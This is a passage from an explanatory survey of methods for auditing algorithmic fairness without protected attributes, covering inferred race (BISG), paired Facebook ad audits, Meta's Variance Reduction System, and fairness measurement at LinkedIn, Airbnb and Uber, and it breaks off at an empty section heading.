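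| Method | Further assumption | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The effects of wrong inclusions and omissions cancel out | Black applicants in mostly white areas get more loans than those elsewhere |
| Weighted | People with the same proxy value have the same outcomes, whatever their group | A lender treats neighbours of different races differently |
| Regression on probabilities | Within a group, outcomes don't vary with the proxy | Residents of richer districts get more loans |
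| Weighted and regression estimates as limits | Both covariances have the same sign | A lender favours a disadvantaged group over its richer neighbours |
| BIRDiE | Surnames don't matter among people of the same race and place | An employer rejects applicants because of their names |

Calculating the full range requires none of these further assumptions, but the range may be too wide to settle whether a disparity exists.

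A small survey can replace some of the assumptions with data, and McCartan and colleagues recommend one as a check. The estimated gap would have a margin of error of about six points either way if an auditor drew 500 people at random from each group in a large population with the first example's approval rates. The district records alone left a range of 80 points. But the survey could be biased if some people refuse to answer, as can checks of companies' profiles.

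## Advertising audits that rely on inferred race

Most of the estimators described so far require each person's outcome and a race probability, but outside auditors of an advertising platform never learn individual outcomes. Facebook tells advertisers how many people saw an ad and breaks the total down by gender, age and region, but not by race. Auditors therefore assemble an audience whose race they know or have inferred, pay to show it ads, and use the totals to work out which part of the audience saw them.

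### Why auditors run ads in pairs

An advertiser chooses an ad's content, audience and budget, and the platform decides who in that audience sees it. Facebook holds an auction each time it can show a user an ad. The ad with the highest total value wins, and that value combines the advertiser's bid with the platform's predictions of how people will respond. If a job ad reaches mostly men, the cause may be those predictions, higher bids for women from other advertisers, or more men being online that day.

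These market effects can be large. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran the same ad with daily budgets between $1 and $50. The audience was over 55% men at the lowest budgets and under 45% men at the highest, probably because women cost more to reach and a low-budget ad loses the auctions for them.

Ali and colleagues introduced the paired-ad audit to separate the algorithm's effects from the market's. The auditor runs two ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so that both face the same competitors and the same users. Any difference between the two sets of recipients, called the delivery skew, must come from how the platform treats the ads' content. If Black users make up 28% of one ad's recipients and 75% of the other's, the skew is 47 percentage points.

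Ali and colleagues first tested an ad about bodybuilding and one about cosmetics. Over 75% of the people shown the bodybuilding ad were men, and over 90% of those shown the cosmetics ad were women. The gap appeared from the start, before users could have reacted to the ads. When the researchers swapped the two images partway through a run, the gender shares reversed within an hour, although men and women clicked about as often as before.

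The researchers then made images 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square while the file still contained the picture. Among American adults, the images chosen to appeal to men reached an audience that was about 60% men, and those chosen to appeal to women reached one that was about 45% men. Viewers could not have caused that difference, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and used the result to choose recipients.

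A paired audit can miss discrimination. If the platform showed every job ad to fewer Black users, both ads in a pair would lose the same share and the skew would be zero. The design detects only differences between ads, so the result depends heavily on which two the auditor picks.

### Reading race from a map

Ali and colleagues used North Carolina's voter file to measure skew by race. They uploaded lists of white voters from around Raleigh and Wilmington, and of Black voters from around Charlotte, Greensboro and Greenville. Facebook reports the television market area where an ad was seen, so they counted a recipient in Raleigh as white and one in Charlotte as Black. They left out the recipients who were outside the chosen areas, about 10% of the total.

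The researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different images. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% men and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% women for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. For housing ads, the share of Black recipients ranged from 51% to 72%, depending on the property.

The housing results are better evidence on race than the job results. Because the audit used each area as a proxy for one race, an ad that appealed more to people in Charlotte than in Raleigh would look racially skewed. Ali and colleagues ran every housing ad twice, the second time with white voters from the Charlotte group of areas and Black voters from the Raleigh group, so that regional tastes would cancel out. They ran the job ads with only one of these arrangements, so regional interest in lumber or taxi work could account for some of the racial skew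 in those ads, but not for the gender skew, which Facebook reports directly.

### Audiences that stay skewed without protected attributes

Skew can also arise earlier, when the platform helps an advertiser choose an audience. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool takes a list of people, such as a firm's customers, and finds other users who resemble them. After fair housing groups sued, Facebook agreed in March 2019 to offer a modified version, called Special Ad Audiences, for housing, job and credit ads. This version did not use age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, ZIP code or the "interested in" field on a user's profile.

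Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether this removed the skew. They gave the Lookalike and Special Ad tools lists of 10,000 voters with a known make-up and ran the same ad for Google's search engine to the resulting audiences. When the list contained only women, the ad reached an audience that was 96.1% women with the Lookalike tool and 91.2% with the Special Ad tool. When the list contained only men, the audiences were over 99% and over 95% men, respectively. Lists of voters aged 18 to 24 produced audiences with an average age of 21.9 with either tool.

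For race, the researchers used Facebook's estimates of how many people an ad could reach. In one case, an ad aimed at an audience could reach 397,000 people a day, but only 360,000 when they excluded a long list of white voters, a difference of 37,000. An ad aimed at the list alone could reach 81,000, so about 46% of the list (37,000 out of 81,000) must have been in the audience. The table shows what share of a list of 900,000 Black voters, and of an equally long list of white voters, was in each audience.

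| Source list | Tool | Share of Black list included | Share of white list included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 Black voters | Lookalike | 61% | 16% |
| | Special Ad | 62% | 12% |
| 10,000 white voters | Lookalike | 17% | 42% |
| | Special Ad | 10% | 36% |

In these four audiences, removing the protected fields didn't reduce the racial skew. With a list of white voters, the Lookalike audience included white voters at 2.5 times the rate of Black voters, and the Special Ad audience at 3.4 times. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 lists for each race, the skew was slightly smaller without the protected fields. Most people in the audiences were not on any of the voter lists, so Sapiezynski and colleagues call the results on race suggestive.

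The remaining data about users can still reveal gender and race, as Facebook Likes do, so a tool that searches for similar people reproduces the skew.

In another test, the team acted as an employer looking for people similar to its current staff, using the email addresses of Facebook employees. Men made up 88% of the people the job ad reached, compared with 54% for an audience based on random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48%, compared with 15% for the random audience.

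### How inferred race hides skew

Audits that depend on voters' recorded race are mostly limited to the South. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) examined what happens when an auditor instead infers race with BISG and builds the audience from those labels.

In their model, the auditor targets equal numbers of people labelled Black and labelled white. The platform shows a neutral ad to a share R of everyone. It shows a skewed ad to a share R × S of Black people and R × (2 − S) of everyone else, where S = 1 means no skew. If R is 10% and S is 0.87, then 8.7% of Black people and 11.3% of everyone else see the skewed ad. In an audience that is actually half Black, Black people would make up 43.5% of the skewed ad's recipients (8.7 out of 20) and 50% of the neutral ad's, a true skew of 6.5 percentage points.

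To get realistic error rates, Imana and colleagues applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters and labelled a person as a given race if the probability for that race exceeded 0.5. Of those labelled Black, 47% were white and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those labelled white, 14% were Black and 3% belonged to other groups. For an audience of 30,000, these rates give the following numbers.

| Label | Black | White | Other | Saw skewed ad | Saw neutral ad |
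|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 7,460 | 7,090 | 450 | 1,501 | 1,500 |
| White | 2,160 | 12,360 | 480 | 1,639 | 1,500 |

The 1,501 in the first row is 8.7% of the 7,460 Black people plus 11.3% of the other 7,540. People labelled Black make up 47.8% of the skewed ad's recipients (1,501 of 3,140) and 50% of the neutral ad's. The auditor therefore measures a skew of 2.2 points, a third of the true figure.

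Imana and colleagues prove that, in this model, inference error always shrinks any skew the auditor measures. Each labelled group mixes people the platform favours with people it doesn't, so the labelled groups differ less than the real ones. If there is no skew, the errors affect both ads equally and the auditor correctly finds none. When the skew is small, the auditor measures a fraction of roughly 1 − p − q of it, where p is the share of people labelled Black who aren't Black and q is the share of people labelled white who are Black. Here that fraction is 1 − 0.50 − 0.14, or 0.36.

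The error rate used in this example is unusually high. Argyle and Barber found a 21% error rate for Black labels in the same state. At that rate, and if 10% of the people labelled white were Black, the auditor would measure a skew of 4.4 points.

Shrinkage matters most when few people see the ads. Imana and colleagues simulated audits in which 6.5% of the audience sees a neutral ad. With an audience of 10,000, the auditor missed true skews of 4 to 13 points (S between about 0.74 and 0.92) that a test using true race would have found. Larger audiences and stricter cut-offs narrowed this range. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered the share of white people among those labelled Black from 47% to 38%, but it also excluded people with less distinctive names and addresses, which makes a large audience harder to assemble.

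### Correcting the measured skew

An auditor who knows the error rates can work back to the true delivery rates without data on individuals. If x is the rate for Black people and y the rate for everyone else, the totals for the skewed ad give two equations, in percent:

0.497x + 0.503y = 10.01

0.144x + 0.856y = 10.93

The left-hand sides describe the mixture of people behind each label, and the right-hand sides are the shares of each labelled group who saw the ad. The solution is x = 8.7 and y = 11.3. Imana and colleagues use such rates to estimate how many Black and white people saw each ad. In the example, 27.6% of the Black and white people who saw the skewed ad are Black, compared with 33.1% for the neutral ad, a skew of 5.5 points. The skew is below 6.5 points because only about a third of this audience is Black, even though the auditor aimed for half.

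In the simulations, the corrected figures were statistically significant in cases where the uncorrected ones were not. This makes the correction look more powerful than it is. It enlarges both real and chance differences between the ads, here by a factor of about 2.5, but the significance test treats the corrected counts as direct observations. With 30,000 people and the simulations' delivery rate, the corrected test would give a false positive about one time in five for a platform with no skew, instead of the intended one in twenty.

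Imana and colleagues acknowledge that they model only the expected error and leave its variation to future work. Until someone models that variation, the correction is more useful for estimating how large a skew is than for deciding whether one exists. The uncorrected test is safer for that decision, but in this example it would need almost nine times as many recipients to be as sensitive as a test that uses true race.

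#### What if the algorithm doesn't respond to true race?

To simplify, the model assumes that everyone of the same race is equally likely to see an ad, that people of other races can be treated like white people, that one ad in each pair is neutral, and that the error rates measured on a sample of voters also hold for the audience. Its most important assumption is that the platform's algorithm responds to people's true race and not to the surname or neighbourhood from which BISG infers it.

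Suppose instead that the algorithm responds to the same clues as BISG, so that it shows the ad to 8.7% of people labelled Black and 11.3% of those labelled white, whatever their actual race. In the audience above, 9.3% of Black people and 10.4% of white people would then see it. The auditor's labels would exaggerate the gap, and the correction would exaggerate it further, giving estimates of 5.0% and 12.4%. The threshold estimator overstated the disparity for the same reason in the example of the lender that treats neighbours alike.

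Imana and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to Meta, which adjusts some of its ad delivery using vectors that summarise users' behaviour. They argue that these vectors probably track true race more closely than BISG does. This is plausible, but behaviour also varies by neighbourhood, and Meta knows where its users are. A real algorithm probably lies somewhere between the two cases, so the correction can overshoot.

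### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Paired audits helped bring about a lawsuit that the American government filed in June 2022 against Meta, Facebook's parent company, over its housing ads. According to the summary in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the lawsuit alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act to choose who would see an ad. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the largest penalty the law allowed. Under the settlement, Meta stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

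#### What the system measures

VRS compares the people who saw an ad with those who could have seen it. The eligible ratio is a group's share of all ad views, for any ad, by people in the advertiser's chosen audience over the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the views of this particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two ratios:

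variance = ½ Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If men account for 40% of an ad's views and women for 60%, and the eligible ratios are 50% each, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so moving 10% of the views from women to men would close the gap. For race, the sum has four terms: African American, Hispanic, white and other.

The eligible ratio counts ad views rather than people, so heavy users weigh more. If equal numbers of men and women are eligible but each woman sees 1.5 times as many ads as each man, the target is 60% women. Variance also differs from the skew in a paired audit because it includes market effects. If an ad reaches too few women because ads shown to women cost more, VRS records a gap even if Meta's predictions played no part.

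*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) explains why Meta's engineers chose the eligible audience as the baseline. It doesn't depend on the ranking algorithm, and Meta already restricts how housing, job and credit advertisers may target people. It also reflects whom the advertiser wants to reach, such as people in a certain region, so the engineers expected the ads to stay reasonably relevant.

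#### BISG for measuring, user vectors for bidding

Meta takes gender from users' own accounts and estimates race with BISG, using ZIP codes for location. To protect privacy, VRS groups the views of each ad into batches, sums the race estimates, and adds random noise to the totals. It doesn't attach an estimate to a person when it decides whether to show an ad.

A second component, called a controller, changes the bids. When a housing ad enters an auction, the controller receives the user's vector and a signal of which groups the ad has under-served so far. It then raises the ad's bid or leaves it alone (in another version, it can lower the bid). Meta trained the controller by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a program for good results. The controller received a positive reward for each additional view by an under-served group and a negative reward for each view by an over-served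 group.

The controller never receives a user's race or gender, but to earn rewards it must learn which user vectors tend to belong to which group. It therefore uses the kind of information that probes find in those vectors to make delivery more even. For race, its training signal is BISG's estimate, so it learns to find people who resemble those BISG classifies as Black or Hispanic.

BISG's errors could make VRS look more successful than it is. Meta uses the same 50% cut-off as the audit example. If delivery depended only on true race, and the error rates were those from North Carolina, a measured gap of 10 points in an evenly split audience would correspond to a true gap of about 36 points. With Argyle and Barber's lower error rate, the true gap would be about 15 points. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann warn that VRS needs a separate analysis because it doesn't use paired ads.

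#### The targets

In January 2023, the government and Meta agreed on what share of housing ads must stay below a given variance.

| Views per ad | Gender, variance up to 5% | Gender, variance up to 10% | Estimated race, variance up to 5% | Estimated race, variance up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 | 78.3% | 90.2% | 56.8% | 80.1% |
| At least 1,000 | 84.5% | 91.7% | 61.0% | 81.0% |

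The agreement therefore allows up to 19% of the ads with at least 1,000 views to exceed a 10% variance by estimated race. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that an ad with 1,000 views counts as much towards the target as one with a million. They used a sample of 32,867 political ads to estimate the effect, assuming that housing ads have a similar range of view counts. Exempting a random 19% of the ads wouldexempt 19% of all views, while exempting the most-viewed 19% would exempt 78.9%. They don't claim that Meta does this, only that the agreement allows it.

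The agreement also measures views rather than people reached. An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has zero variance by gender. A platform can lower the variance by showing an ad to fewer members of the over-served group without showing it to more members of the other, which critics call levelling down. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer based on this evaluation, turns the criticisms into minimum standards. For example, a system should balance the number of people reached, cover large campaigns as well as small ones, and protect against discrimination on other grounds, such as disability and national origin.

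### Testing VRS with real ads

Imana and colleagues tested VRS by running identical ads with and without it. They assumed that Meta applies VRS to any ad that an advertiser declares to be about housing, so they took ads for other things, such as a hair product, golf, university courses and insurance, and declared one copy of each as housing. Every copy had a budget of $20 and an audience of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Six ads, three audiences and two attributes gave 36 comparisons. The race labels came from the voter file and the map method, so the experiment also tested VRS against self-reported race.

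VRS reduced the variance by race from above 10% in all 18 comparisons to below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by gender was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons without VRS, which left little to improve. At least for these ads, VRS made delivery more even by self-reported race despite errors in BISG.

One part of this test is circular. Outsiders can't see Meta's eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that ran with VRS, and those ads are bound to lie close to their own average. But a separate check supports the estimate. Facebook had matched more of the white voters than of the Black voters to accounts, so Black voters made up about 43% of the people the ads could reach, close to the 42% average for the ads with VRS.

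Ads with VRS also reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same budget, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. In four of the six comparisons for the hair product, which Facebook otherwise showed mostly to Black users and women, the ad reached fewer people in both groups. VRS could raise the cost by steering an ad away from the people the platform can reach most cheaply. But the comparison assumes that declaring an ad as housing changes nothing except VRS. The two copies of the ad also went to different samples of voters to keep them from competing with each other, so they faced slightly different competition from other advertisers.

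Meta has voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, for which the settlement sets no targets. Imana and colleagues tested this extension with the hair product ad. Its recipients were 43% to 44% Black when they declared it as a housing ad and 55% to 60% Black when they declared it as a job or credit ad, much closer to the 60% to 65% without VRS. The difference is large, but it comes from one ad and three audiences, and it doesn't show how VRS affects real job ads.

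As a simpler alternative, the researchers split the $20 equally between four campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than VRS, at a lower cost. An advertiser who doesn't know the audience's race can't do this, and Meta bars advertisers from targeting housing ads by gender or race. Meta could split budgets on their behalf, but it would have to infer race and then use it to sort individuals into campaigns, not only to estimate totals.

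### What outsiders and the official reviewer can check

Anyone with an advertising account can run these experiments, which can establish cause and effect because the auditor controls the content, budget and timing. A difference in delivery shows that the platform responds to what the auditor changed. The experiments can't show which signals the algorithm used, or how many real housing ads have skewed audiences, because auditors see only the ads they pay for. The tests based on North Carolina's voter file cover only Black and white voters, although VRS also has a target for Hispanic users.

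The official reviewer sees data on more ads, but in less detail. Meta and the government selected Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta pays, to verify whether Meta met the targets. Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse totals for each housing ad with at least 300 views. Guidehouse recalculated the variances and found no difference from the coverage Meta had reported. Another of its reports had the same result. This confirms Meta's arithmetic, but not the totals or the BISG estimates behind them. Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no data on costs.

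Meta adds noise both to the counts that steer VRS and to the data for the reviewer, without disclosing how much. This makes any discrepancy between Meta's figures and an outside test harder to interpret, because Meta could attribute it to the noise. Imana and colleagues also question what the noise protects, since anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can calculate the BISG estimate.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* announced court oversight and regular reviews until 27 June 2026, and set out no obligations beyond that date. Researchers don't need the settlement to repeat the comparison of ads with and without VRS, but they can't calculate the share of all housing ads that meets the targets without Meta's cooperation.

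## Audits of recommenders, rankings and other platforms when attributes are missing

Auditors of recommenders, search engines and hiring sites measure whether the results serve all groups of users equally well, and whether the people in the results, such as job applicants or musicians, get equal exposure. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, call these the viewer side and the candidate side. Advertising audits instead measure who receives an ad.

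A common test of fairness to viewers compares the average NDCG of each group. If a user wants only one of the listed items, NDCG is 1 when that item comes first, 0.63 when it comes second and 0.43 when it comes fourth. An average over all users can hide worse results for a small group. If 10% of users average 0.40 and everyone else averages 0.60, the overall average is still 0.58.

A service that knows its users' gender can compute each group's average directly. If it has only race probabilities, it can use the weighted estimator, but it will miss any difference in quality between people with the same surname and address.

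### How two wrong labels change a ranking of ten

A candidate's exposure depends on rank, because people pay most attention to the top of a list. A common formula gives the candidate at rank k an exposure of 1/log₂(k + 1), so the first candidate gets 1, the second 0.63 and the tenth 0.29.

Suppose a hiring site ranks five men and five women, with the men at ranks 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7. A proxy labels one man as a woman and one woman as a man. The table shows how the result depends on the ranks of those two people. The last column gives the share of all 25 man–woman pairs in which the man ranks higher. In a fair ranking, this share would be about 50%.

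| Labels | Women's share of exposure | Pairs with the man ahead |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 37% | 88% |
| Wrong at ranks 5 and 6 | 38% | 84% |
| Wrong at ranks 4 and 7 | 35% | 100% |
| Wrong at ranks 1 and 9 | 53% | 56% |

In each of the last three rows, the proxy is 80% accurate and gives the correct number of women. Errors at ranks 5 and 6 have little effect on the results, but errors at ranks 1 and 9 make women appear to get more exposure than men. In the last row, the two measures also give opposite results, because men still rank higher in most pairs.

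The exposure figures also depend on how quickly attention is assumed to fall down the list. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson, 2021) studies lists of 300 people and uses a curve on which the tenth person gets 87% as much attention as the first. On that curve, the women in this example would get 49% of the exposure even with correct labels.

### Re-ranking people by inferred race and gender

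Some companies also use demographic labels to change a ranking. LinkedIn developed an algorithm called DetConstSort for recruiters' searches. For every k, the number of people from each group in the top k results must be at least k times the group's population share, rounded down. Within those limits, the algorithm keeps people with higher scores as high as possible.

With correct labels, DetConstSort would rearrange the ten applicants so that men and women alternate, which would raise women's share of exposure from 37% to 45%. But the errors at ranks 1 and 9 make the original list appear to meet every requirement, so the algorithm would leave it unchanged and the site's operators would believe it was fair.

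Ghosh and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,251 chess players ranked by rating, 3,308 American startup founders ranked by early funding, and 1,115 equestrians ranked by their sport's federation. The people in the lists reported their own gender, and workers judged their race from photographs. The researchers re-ranked each list with these reference labels and again with labels from software. Three of the software combinations inferred race and gender from names, and a fourth inferred both from faces.

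For the chess players, every set of inferred labels produced a much less fair ranking than the reference labels did, and one tool's labels produced a less fair ranking than the original. That tool had labelled 15 white men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as white. The algorithm gave places meant for Hispanic men to the 17 men wrongly labelled as Hispanic, so actual Hispanic men were less well represented at the top than in the original ranking.

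The founders' list was already fairly balanced, and wrong labels distorted it. One tool labelled three highly ranked Black men as Asian or white. DetConstSort made up for their apparent absence by moving two low-ranked Black men almost to the top, so Black men became over-represented.

Inferred labels worked better for the equestrians, bringing the overall ranking close to the one based on reference labels. But most of the tools mislabelled the Asian men, who remained under-represented. There were only seven Asian men, and the one tool that helped them identified six of them. Results for such small groups depend on a few labels, so the study can't give typical error sizes. It does show that re-ranking with inferred labels can harm a group that the original ranking treated fairly.

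A company might not notice that the labels were wrong, because re-ranking hardly changed the lists' NDCG either way. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using inferred labels in these algorithms unless the labels are extremely accurate. They also consider algorithms that work with probabilities, but these are fair only on average over many rankings. That may be acceptable on a dating site, but it may not be in hiring, where an employer might fill a job from a single list.

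Researchers have tried to make recommender training less sensitive to wrong labels. *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* (2025) uses several language-model agents with different roles to infer each user's hidden attribute. The method combines their answers and reasons, allows for possible mislabelling, and trains the recommender to make suggestions that are independent of the attribute. Combining answers helps if the agents make different mistakes. If they share a stereotype, such as the link between technical subjects and men that appeared in the ChatGPT histories, the combined answer will repeat it. Making suggestions independent of the attribute is also a different goal from making them equally good for each group, as with the removal of gender from user vectors.

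### Correcting the measure

An auditor who can't fix individual labels may still be able to correct the fairness measure. In *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information*, Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) start by proving that this correction requires assumptions. Suppose everyone in the top half of a ranking is labelled "man" and everyone in the bottom half "woman". The labels may be correct, and the ranking as unfair as it can be. Or the proxy may label high scorers as men and low scorers as women when true gender is unrelated to rank. The auditor would see the same records in both cases.

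Ghazimatin and colleagues then derive corrections under two alternative assumptions. One is that, among people of the same gender, the proxy's errors are unrelated to rank. This is plausible if the proxy uses first names and the ranking uses test scores. Let p be the share of men whom the proxy labels as women, and q the share of women whom it labels as men. Their formula for exposure then amounts to

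true share = (labelled share − p) / (1 − p − q)

In the ranking of ten, p and q are both 0.2. If the two errors fell on a random man and a random woman, women's labelled share would average 42%, and the formula would turn this back into 37%. But in the single case with errors at ranks 1 and 9, it turns 53% into 54%, which is further from the truth. The correction therefore needs long rankings or many of them. In simulations with between 100 and 100,000 people, its error shrank towards zero as the number of people grew.

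The other assumption is that, among people with the same label, true gender is unrelated to rank. This could hold if the ranking system used the proxy's label. The two assumptions lead to very different corrections. Suppose half the people are women, p and q are both 0.2, and, going by the labels, a man ranks ahead in 65% of pairs and a woman in 35%, a gap of 30 points. The true gap would be 50 points under the first assumption and 18 points under the second. Imana and colleagues' correction for advertising audits depends on the same choice.

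Ghazimatin and colleagues tested the first correction on two real datasets. They inferred the gender of authors on the book site Goodreads from first names, with 90% accuracy, and ranked the authors by number of fans. They also inferred from surnames whether footballers were English or German, with 77% accuracy, and ranked the players by market value. In both cases, the corrected measures were much closer to the true ones.

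The tests of the second correction are less informative about real audits, because the researchers made the assumption hold by feeding the predicted labels into the model that produced the ranking. An auditor can check either assumption only with true labels, predicted labels and ranks for the same people. With all three, the auditor could often measure the disparity directly.

### Estimating a group's share without labelling individuals

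The formula for exposure is a form of quantification, the approach that Fabris and colleagues propose for estimating a group's share of a set without deciding who belongs to it. The simplest method starts from a classifier's labels and corrects their total:

true share = (labelled share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Suppose a video site recommends 1,000 of its 5,000 creators. A classifier correctly labels 80% of women and wrongly labels 10% of men as women. It labels 30% of the recommended creators and 45% of the others as women. After correcting for the classifier's errors, the estimated share of women is (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 28.6% among the recommended creators and (0.45 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 50% among the others.

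After correction, the recommended set contains about 286 women and 714 men, and the other set contains 2,000 of each. The site recommends 12.5% of women and 26.3% of men, a gap of 13.8 points. The uncorrected labels would have given 14.3% and 24.1%, a gap of 9.9 points.

This correction assumes that the error rates are the same in both sets. If the classifier found only 60% of the women among recommended creators, perhaps because successful women more often use a channel name instead of their own, women's true share would be 40% and the gap 6.4 points. The uncorrected estimate would then have been closer to the truth. The formula can also give impossible results for small sets, such as a share of −7% if the classifier labelled one of 20 creators as a woman.

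The auditor needs only totals, so nobody has to store a label for each person, although the classifier still has to process everyone's data. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (2025) applies this approach to search results, which often come in small sets.

### Direction and size of disparities among Uber users

In *Imperfect Inferences*, Rieke, Hsu and colleagues (2022) tested several proxies for race on the same group of Uber users, who had reported their race and agreed to share it for research. Appel, Borden and colleagues describe the results in *Promises and Limits of Inferring Protected-Class Data for Disparate Impact Testing*, a report on a 2023 conference. One of those colleagues, Dan Svirsky, also co-wrote the Uber study.

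The Uber study compared methods based on names, on names and addresses, and on the population of the places where trips started and ended. The outcomes included exposure to pollution and use of an iPhone. For every outcome, at least four of five methods showed the same group with the higher figure, but the size of the difference varied by method.

Knowing the direction of a disparity may be enough to decide whether to investigate it, but a company that wants to know whether a change has halved the disparity also needs its size. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because methods that use names tend to make the same mistakes. Appel and colleagues point out that an auditor using only one method might have picked the one that disagreed with the other four.

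They recommend using several methods and examining why the results differ. The location-based methods, for instance, captured more of the difference in pollution, which depends on location. This is useful for finding a cause, but it also means that a proxy's result partly reflects the data used to build the proxy.

A name is an especially suitable proxy when people react to the name itself. Uber drivers see a passenger's rating before they accept a ride and the passenger's name afterwards. Knittel, MacKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Using Information to Curb Racial Discrimination*, found that drivers cancelled more often when the passenger's name was more likely to belong to an African American. Showing the rating in larger type eliminated the difference in cancellations.

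### LinkedIn's encrypted race estimates

LinkedIn has race or ethnicity data for only about 6% of its American members, who reported it in a voluntary survey. Osoba and colleagues, who built LinkedIn's measurement system, first tried to correct statistically for differences between members who answered the survey and those who didn't. As with the Uber data, the estimates had the right direction, but their size was hard to get right.

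LinkedIn's current system combines the survey answers with BISG estimates at the level of ZIP code areas. To protect respondents, it randomly replaces about 5% of their answers with another category. It also slightly lowers any probability above 0.825, so that a survey answer doesn't stand out from a confident BISG estimate.

The responsible AI team, which has the race probabilities, then does the calculation with the product team, which has the results of the ranking system under test.

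1. The responsible AI team encrypts its member IDs and race probabilities, sends them to the product team and deletes its readable copy.
2. The product team adds a second layer of encryption to the IDs, shuffles the rows and returns them. It also sends its own table, with IDs and results encrypted.
3. The responsible AI team adds its layer to the IDs in that table. Because the order of the layers doesn't matter, a member now has the same doubly encrypted ID in both tables. The team joins the tables and deletes the IDs.
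4. The responsible AI team decrypts the race probabilities, which no longer have an ID attached. It multiplies the results by them and adds up the products, using a form of encryption that allows this without revealing the results.
5. The product team decrypts the totals and divides them to get an average for each group.

Neither team sees a member's identity, race probabilities and results together. LinkedIn's 2024 paper on the design, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.*, had demonstrated the estimates without this encrypted arithmetic.

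Osoba and colleagues report two tests of working products. In one, they compared people at neighbouring ranks in a system that ranks members. If members of one group were regularly more relevant than those ranked just above them, the system would be ranking that group too low. They found no significant sign of this in the top six ranks. To have enough pairs, they merged Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group, so a disadvantage for one could have cancelled out an advantage for another.

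The other test compared the quality of recommendations for viewers in six racial groups. LinkedIn classed the system as having low bias because the groups' 96% confidence intervals all overlapped. This standard is more lenient than an ordinary significance test. For two independent, equally precise estimates, a difference is significant at the 5% level once it reaches about 2.8 standard errors, but the 95% intervals overlap until it reaches 3.9. Osoba and colleagues also acknowledge that members whose names and addresses reveal little about their race pull the measured disparity towards zero. The test could therefore miss a moderate disparity.

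All six groups had an average NDCG below 80% of the overall figure, which would be impossible if the group averages and the overall figure covered the same users. The researchers think this is probably because the race test leaves out members abroad and in some American states with stricter privacy laws.

On artificial data, the encrypted calculation reproduced the correct answers to within 0.0003. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how BISG's errors affect the results, because race was unrelated to the outcomes in those data and wrong race estimates could not have changed the answers.

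Outsiders can study and copy LinkedIn's method, but they can't verify its results, because both teams belong to LinkedIn and the system deletes the data on individual members after each run.

### Airbnb's measure of perceived race

Airbnb wanted to know whether hosts reject Black guests more often than white guests. Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, used perceived race because discrimination usually results from how one person sees another. An outside partner records the race that a guest's first name and profile photo suggest.

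The partner may judge a guest's race differently from the host. Airbnb now shows hosts a guest's photo only after they confirm the booking, so a host who has to approve a request may know only the name, while the partner's label also reflects the photo. Airbnb can still use the label to check whether guests who look Black fare worse, but the label no longer matches the information hosts have when they decide.

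Airbnb's privacy design aims to prevent anyone from using the data to find out how the partner classified large numbers of guests. Even with names removed, if only one guest had 11 accepted requests and one rejection, anyone who knew those numbers could find that guest's row. Airbnb therefore groups or removes unusual records until at least k guests share each combination of values, a condition called k-anonymity.

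If all members of a group have the same label, knowing that someone is in the group still reveals their race. The second condition, p-sensitivity, therefore requires at least p different labels in each group, and Airbnb changes some labels to meet it. Encryption prevents Airbnb from linking the partner's labels to individual accounts.

These changes deliberately add errors to the data. In simulations, Basu and colleagues found that they increased the smallest change Airbnb could reliably detect by up to 20%. Offsetting a 20% increase would take about 44% more guests, because precision grows with the square root of the sample size. A large company can find enough guests to measure the gap between Black and white guests, but this would be harder when the group being studied is small.

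Airbnb had privacy experts, civil rights groups and academics review the design, and invites other companies to copy it. Outsiders can't recalculate the acceptance gap because they don't have the booking data, but they can run their own experiments. Appel and colleagues cite one by Edelman, Luca and Svirsky (2017), which found that Airbnb hosts' rejection rates differed when the researchers changed only the guest's name.

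### Twitter's comparison of counties

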